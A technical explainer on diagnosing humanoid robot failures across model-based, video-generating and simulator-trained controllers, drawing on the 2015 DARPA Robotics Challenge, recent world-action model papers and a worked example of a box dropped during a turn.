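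Whether learned software performs a safety function matters more for humanoids than for most machines. A manufacturer can keep learned software out of a wheeled robot's safety functions by having a certified scanner cut the power to the wheels. But a biped with an RL balance layer relies on the learned network to carry out the emergency stop, so the manufacturer can't easily argue that the network has no safety function. If ISO 25785-1 is published on schedule, manufacturers will have to make this case in Europe for about 18 months without a dedicated standard.

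In the meantime, a buyer can ask for evidence. The supplier should be able to show the longest stopping distance it has measured with the heaviest load, on the most slippery permitted floor, and with stop commands sent at random moments in the step. If the robot stays upright through 299 such stops, the buyer can be 95% confident that it falls in less than 1% of stops under those conditions.

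## Finding the cause when a robot fails

A video of a fall or a dropped box rarely shows the cause. A foot can slip because the floor is wet or because the robot put its weight on that foot too early. To find the cause, engineers look for the first moment when a measurement differed from the controller's prediction, then change one thing and repeat the run.

The approaches differ in how much they record of the robot's expected behavior. A model-based controller logs its planned motion and forces, and a video policy may leave a predicted clip. An RL policy leaves neither, so engineers have to recreate the failure in simulation.

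### Lessons from the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge

One of the best public records of humanoid failures is more than ten years old. It covers the 2015 finals of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which robots drove a car, opened a door, turned a valve and used a drill while remote operators supervised. For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' voluntary accounts and reviewed the footage. They ran a team in the contest, but they also list their own mistakes.

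Many of the causes had little to do with control theory. Each of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Three teams had software bugs that hurt performance or caused falls, despite extensive testing on replicas of the course. The reviewers' own Atlas ran for hours or at most days between hardware failures, and its forearm motors overheated and shut down. An engineer should therefore check the operator's commands, fault codes, motor temperatures and recent software changes before adjusting the controller.

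Small differences from practice also mattered. The winning team, KAIST, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell. If the ground is 4 centimetres lower than expected and the foot comes down at half a metre per second, the foot lands 80 milliseconds late. An MPC updating 50 times a second makes four plans in that time, all relying on a force that the ground isn't yet supplying.

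Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that fast movement caused falls. They argue that robots often push or pull themselves over, and that researchers had focused too much on recovering from outside pushes. In a rehearsal, the padding around their Atlas's head caught on a door frame as the robot stepped sideways. Their software estimated outside forces by comparing the robot's motion with the model. When the estimate changed sharply, the controller kept both feet on the ground.

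During the drilling task, a similar check, based on the capture point corrected for outside forces, froze the robot before it pushed itself over. By the earlier pendulum equation, a steady 50-newton push on a 90-kilogram robot has the same effect as moving its capture point about 5 centimetres, nearly half the margin at the toes. The uncorrected capture point doesn't include this effect. The team also found that checks based on the centre of mass usually gave a warning too late, while those based on the centre of pressure gave too many false alarms.

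### When a model-based controller fails

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tips after lifting | Wrong mass | Stand still and compare the total force under the feet with the model's | Correct the mass |
| Foot or box slides while the plan is within its friction limit | Friction value too high | Compare the measured sideways and perpendicular forces at the moment of slipping | Lower the value |
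| Jolt at a footstep | Contact earlier or later than planned | Compare the schedule with the foot sensor | Correct the ground height or the schedule |
| Robot stops in front of an obstacle | Missed object, or no suitable motion | Look for the object among the detected surfaces | Fix perception or the map, or add a motion |
| Plan suddenly gets worse | Optimiser stuck or out of time | Solve the logged problem again with more time and other starting guesses | Better starting guess, shorter horizon or smaller model |
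| Error remains whatever the settings | Material that the equations don't cover | Fit every parameter to the recording | Different model or a learned policy |

The 2021 Atlas is an example of the fourth row. Marion described it as stopping when a box had moved too far. An observer couldn't tell whether the camera had failed to detect the box or the library had no jump that would reach it. An engineer can tell which from the log, because the software outlines each obstacle face it detects. If the box has no outline, adding a jump to the library won't fix the failure.

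If giving the optimiser more time produces a good plan, it was too slow. If only a different starting guess helps, the optimiser was stuck at a poor solution. If neither helps, the constraints probably conflict or the model is wrong.

A jolt can also occur when the foot lands on time. Atkeson and colleagues found that their whole-body controller's commands jumped whenever a contact began or ended, because the optimisation problem changed size. They fixed this by keeping the size constant and phasing in the constraints.

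Even a modular system's log contains only what someone chose to model or measure. Atkeson and colleagues list physical effects missing from their models, including slack bearings, bending links, and friction that varied with dirt and leaking oil. Engineers can hide the error from one of these effects by adjusting the wrong parameter. If an arm sags because a link bends, increasing the mass in the model may correct the arm's height when it is stretched out but make the height worse when it is folded. Engineers should therefore check each repair in a second posture.

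Some objects are too hard to model with the accuracy this kind of repair needs. Boston Dynamics said in 2025 that rope, cloth and a 22-pound (10-kilogram) tyre would be extremely difficult to handle with traditional programming, and used a policy trained on demonstrations instead.

### When a video policy fails

If the policy generates video, an engineer can save each predicted clip and compare it with what the cameras recorded:

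| Predicted clip | What the robot did | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand grasps the object | Stopped short or reached too far | Wrong depth | Depth or stereo cameras |
| Hand takes the wrong object | The same | Misread instruction or scene | Fuller captions, more varied demonstrations |
| Object jumps or the arm bends | Moved jerkily or missed | Faulty video | Reject the clip; train on more robot video |
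| Task succeeds | Hands took another path | Wrong actions or poor joint tracking | Retrain the inverse dynamics model or fix the tracking |
| Task succeeds | Hands took the right path but the object slipped | Wrong force | Add touch or force sensing |
| Correct at first, then wrong | Continued with an outdated plan | Drift or late reaction | Use new images sooner |

When 1X asked its model 1XWM for a video of its humanoid NEO pulling a tissue, the model sometimes generated one of NEO picking up the whole tissue box. A person can catch this mistake before the robot moves. Depth errors, which make the hand stop short or overshoot, are harder to catch. 1X attributes them partly to pretraining on video from single cameras, and suggests adding depth or stereo input.

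A hand may also stop short because the inverse dynamics model extracted the wrong actions. To check, an engineer can run that model on real footage of a successful reach. If the extracted actions match the recorded ones, the generated clip is probably at fault. 1X uses a related test to choose between versions of its video model. It extracts actions from generated clips and measures how far they are from the real ones. *EVA* (2026) describes how the two kinds of error can combine when a deformed arm or a sudden jump in the video leads to unstable motor commands.

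NEO's failures at pouring cereal and drawing a smiley face are harder to explain. 1X says only that such dexterous tasks remain challenging. Drawing requires accurate depth and steady pressure, while pouring requires the robot to react to the flow, which 1XWM can't do during a five-second motion. Repeating the drawing task with a spring-loaded pen would help narrow down the cause of that failure. If NEO could then draw the face, the problem was probably depth or pressure rather than the path of the hand.

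Ye and colleagues blamed errors in the predicted video for most of DreamZero's failures, but Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) found in *GreenWAM* that how often the video is wrong depends on the setting. They reviewed 40 failures of a world-action model in simulation. In 19 of the 20 failures in familiar scenes, the video correctly predicted what the robot would do, including the bad outcome. The model might predict blocks stacked in the wrong order, and the robot would then stack them that way. More realistic video wouldn't fix these failures, because the policy is choosing the wrong actions.

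In scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, 13 of 20 failures came from misreading the scene. Either the prediction was wrong, or the robot followed a prediction that showed it grasping the wrong object. DreamZero's tests used unfamiliar rooms, so its finding is compatible with this one. With only 20 failures, the true share in changed scenes could be between about 41% and 85%.

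Sidorov and colleagues also changed one condition at a time. Success fell by 12 percentage points with new backgrounds and by 8 when the table was 3 centimetres higher or lower, while clutter and lighting changed it by less than a point. Engineers can address the background problem by replacing the backgrounds in existing training images, because the recorded motions remain correct. They need new demonstrations for different table heights, because the hand has to follow a different path.

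Replanning more often may reduce drift and late reactions, but it can also make the robot fail more often. When the robot executed 8 predicted steps instead of 16 before replanning, success in familiar scenes fell by 14.8 points. A team should test this change before relying on it.

Comparing clips is also less useful when a model predicts success whatever the robot does. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the prompt stated that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the video generator Wan2.2 showed a successful lift. As with 1X's simulator, the training data probably contained too few failures. A clip without visible faults may also show motion that a robot cannot carry out, a limitation that *RoboGaze* (2026) acknowledges in its own checklist for generated video. Chen and colleagues found such clips in the comparison with a physics simulator described earlier.

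Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this optimism in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by weakening the grip, and ran the altered actions to see which failed. They also tested models on 30 failed attempts by a real arm to move a cup. A model they had fine-tuned only on successes predicted something closer to success in 27 of the attempts. Two models also trained on the altered runs did so in 10 and 12.

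The repair made some results worse. In one set of simulated tasks, the model scored 38% of successful runs as failures, up from 31% before the repair. In another simulator, brief retraining on altered grasps cut a policy's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, although longer training brought it back to 26. After any retraining, a team should repeat the tests that the old version passed.

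Adding demonstrations is often simpler. Early versions of Atlas's 2025 policy didn't react when a part fell or a bin lid closed. Boston Dynamics recorded examples of recovery and retrained the network without changing the algorithm. Neither that policy nor Fast-WAM leaves predicted clips to examine after a failure.

### When a simulator-trained policy fails

An RL policy's log contains sensor readings, incoming commands and joint targets. An engineer can see that a knee bent too late, but the log records no planned force that would show whether the policy was adjusting in advance for a heavier load. The most useful test is to start a simulated robot in the state recorded just before the failure and run the policy with the same commands.

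If the simulated robot fails too, the engineer can vary the load, friction and starting position to find where failures begin. Failures that begin near the edge of the training range suggest that the range was too narrow. The G1 that climbed boxes without cameras had this problem with its starting position. But Atlas carried a fridge well above the weight used in training, so a failure outside the range doesn't prove that the range caused it.

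If the simulated robot succeeds where the real one failed, the simulator probably lacks something that matters. The engineer can replay the recorded commands in simulation, half a second at a time, and see which joint first moves differently from the real one. The policy may have learned to exploit the simulator's error, as with the G1 jumps that worked in simulation and failed on landing. If the simulated motor is wrong, widening the training ranges for other parameters won't help.

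A robot may also fail because its reward favours behaviour the designer didn't want. Suppose a policy loses 20 points for dropping a box, but would lose 30 for lagging behind the reference motion if it turned slowly enough to keep hold of the box. The policy then scores higher by dropping it. To check for this, an engineer can reproduce the failure and a good run in simulation and score both with the training reward. If the failure scores higher, more training will probably make the problem worse.

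The repair nearly always involves retraining, but Rodriguez and colleagues report a cycle of only one day. In the meantime, engineers can limit the commands the policy receives, for example by capping its turning speed.

### Do camera-led policies rely too much on sight?

Rodriguez and colleagues criticise policies that rely on cameras and fingertips, arguing that the most important part of a heavy lift happens during contact. They think a humanoid should be able to hold a box between its forearms and biceps, or use its knees to raise a heavy object from the floor to its thighs.

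*Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) provides good evidence that visual models capture little about force. The researchers took 13 models trained on images, video or robot data, kept their weights fixed, and trained a simple readout to predict measured contact force from each model's features. For most models, the features indicated when contact occurred but not how hard it was. The best explained at most 17% of the variation in force. On recordings of people opening doors and drawers, most did worse than always guessing the average force.

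A simple readout might miss information that a larger network could use. But when Tristram and colleagues fine-tuned the best model on force measurements, it tracked changes in force better, even on a dataset it hadn't trained on, so video seems to contain some information about force that ordinary training doesn't extract. Training on more robot data didn't reliably help.

Projects that add touch offer the best answer to the criticism. *HiTac-WAM* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a world-action model that generates several possible action chunks. For each chunk, a second part of the model predicts whether the gripper will make contact, how its soft touch sensors will deform, and whether the object will slip. The robot executes the best-scoring chunk and compares the prediction with its sensor readings. If the two keep differing, the robot backs away and tries again.

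They tested it on a real robot that grasped chips, wiped a blackboard and inserted a USB plug:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| One action chunk, no selection | 31.1% |
| Best of several, judged by progress in the predicted video | 35.6% |
| Best of several, judged by predicted touch as well | 61.1% |
| The same, with checking and retries | 72.2% |

Choosing by video alone barely helped, while adding touch nearly doubled the success rate. This strongly suggests that the generated videos lacked information needed for the task.

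Other projects add touch or force. *CW-WAM* (2026) predicts contact forces and torques alongside video and motion. *VTAM* (2026) estimates force from how a touch sensor's surface moves, and reports 75% to 95% success on four real tasks. *Dream-Tac* (2026) gives touch more influence when contact matters, and beat the video-based Cosmos Policy by 31.6% in real tests. But *Tactile-WAM* (2026) reports that simply mixing touch with video can make both the video and the actions worse, because touch datasets are much smaller. It therefore lets the action part of the network use touch but keeps touch out of the video part.

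These results suggest that the dependence on sight is a weakness of current sensors and training data, and that a policy that predicts video can also use force. The criticism about fingertips is harder to answer because HiTac-WAM's sensors are on its gripper, where they don't help a robot hold a box against its chest. Atkeson and colleagues were already calling for sensitive skin over the whole body in 2015. Atlas's fridge policy worked without such skin by sensing the load through the robot's joints. A video policy could use a similar lower layer, but it would need an interface that lets it command contact with the forearms or chest, not just set targets for the hands and feet.

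### Worked example: a heavy box dropped while turning

Suppose the 90-kilogram robot lifts a box between its palms without trouble, then drops it at the start of a turn. Each palm holds up half the weight by friction. As the turn begins, the box accelerates sideways, so one palm presses harder and the other more lightly. The lighter one will slip unless the average force per palm, N, satisfies

N ≥ mg/(2μ) + ma/2

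Here m is the mass of the box, μ is the friction coefficient and a is the sideways acceleration. If the box is half a metre from the axis of the turn and the robot reaches 1 radian per second in a sixth of a second, a is 3 metres per second squared. A 10-kilogram box with μ = 0.5 then needs 113 newtons per palm. If the controller adds a 15% margin, it squeezes with 130 newtons.

| Actual box | Force needed standing still | Force needed at the start of the turn | Result at 130 newtons |
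|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg, μ = 0.5 | 98 N | 113 N | Holds |
| 12 kg, μ = 0.5 | 118 N | 136 N | Slips in the turn |
| 10 kg, μ = 0.42 | 117 N | 132 N | Slips in the turn |

The heavier box and the more slippery one would fail in the same way on video.

**Model-based control.** The log contains the assumed mass and friction and the planned 130 newtons. The engineer first uses the joint torques to check that the hands delivered that force. If they did, the engineer checks the mass using the total force under the feet while the robot stood still, which would be about 20 newtons higher than expected for a 12-kilogram box. If the assumed mass was right, friction is the likely cause.

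An object tracker can also help establish when the slip began. Boston Dynamics' *Making Atlas See the World* describes one that combines camera images with joint positions and, when necessary, forces. The tracker can report that an object is slipping from the robot's grasp. The engineer can then correct the wrong value or start the turn more gently. If the robot takes half a second to reach the same turning speed, the force needed for the 12-kilogram box drops to 124 newtons, so the existing grip would hold.

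When a robot controlled by a video policy drops a box during a turn, the engineer first checks the predicted clip. If the clip shows the box falling, the policy chose a bad action even though its prediction was right. If it shows the box staying in the hands, the engineer repeats the turn with a lighter box that looks the same. If the robot drops only the heavy box, the policy is probably not adjusting its grip to the weight. If it drops both, the engineer should check the hand positions and friction.

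More demonstrations with heavy boxes may help, but if the boxes look alike and the policy has no force or joint information, it can only learn to treat every box as heavy, which could crush a fragile one. Adding touch or joint torque as an input would let the policy distinguish light boxes from heavy ones. Replanning alone is too slow to save a dropped box, which falls about 40 centimetres during DreamZero's worst-case delay of 0.29 seconds.

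If the robot runs a simulator-trained policy, the engineer recreates the start of the turn in simulation with the measured weight and friction. If the simulated robot also drops the box, the engineer next checks the range of conditions used in training and the reward. If it keeps hold of the box, the simulated palms may be too sticky or the arm motors too strong. Pulling a box from the real robot's hands with a force gauge would measure the grip directly. The engineer can then correct the simulator and retrain the policy.

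On a layered robot, the engineer should also compare the turn the upper layer commanded with the one the lower layer performed. If the upper layer commanded the abrupt start, limiting that command may be enough. One successful turn doesn't confirm a repair. If the robot used to drop one box in ten, it would need 29 turns in a row without a drop to show with 95% confidence that it now drops fewer.
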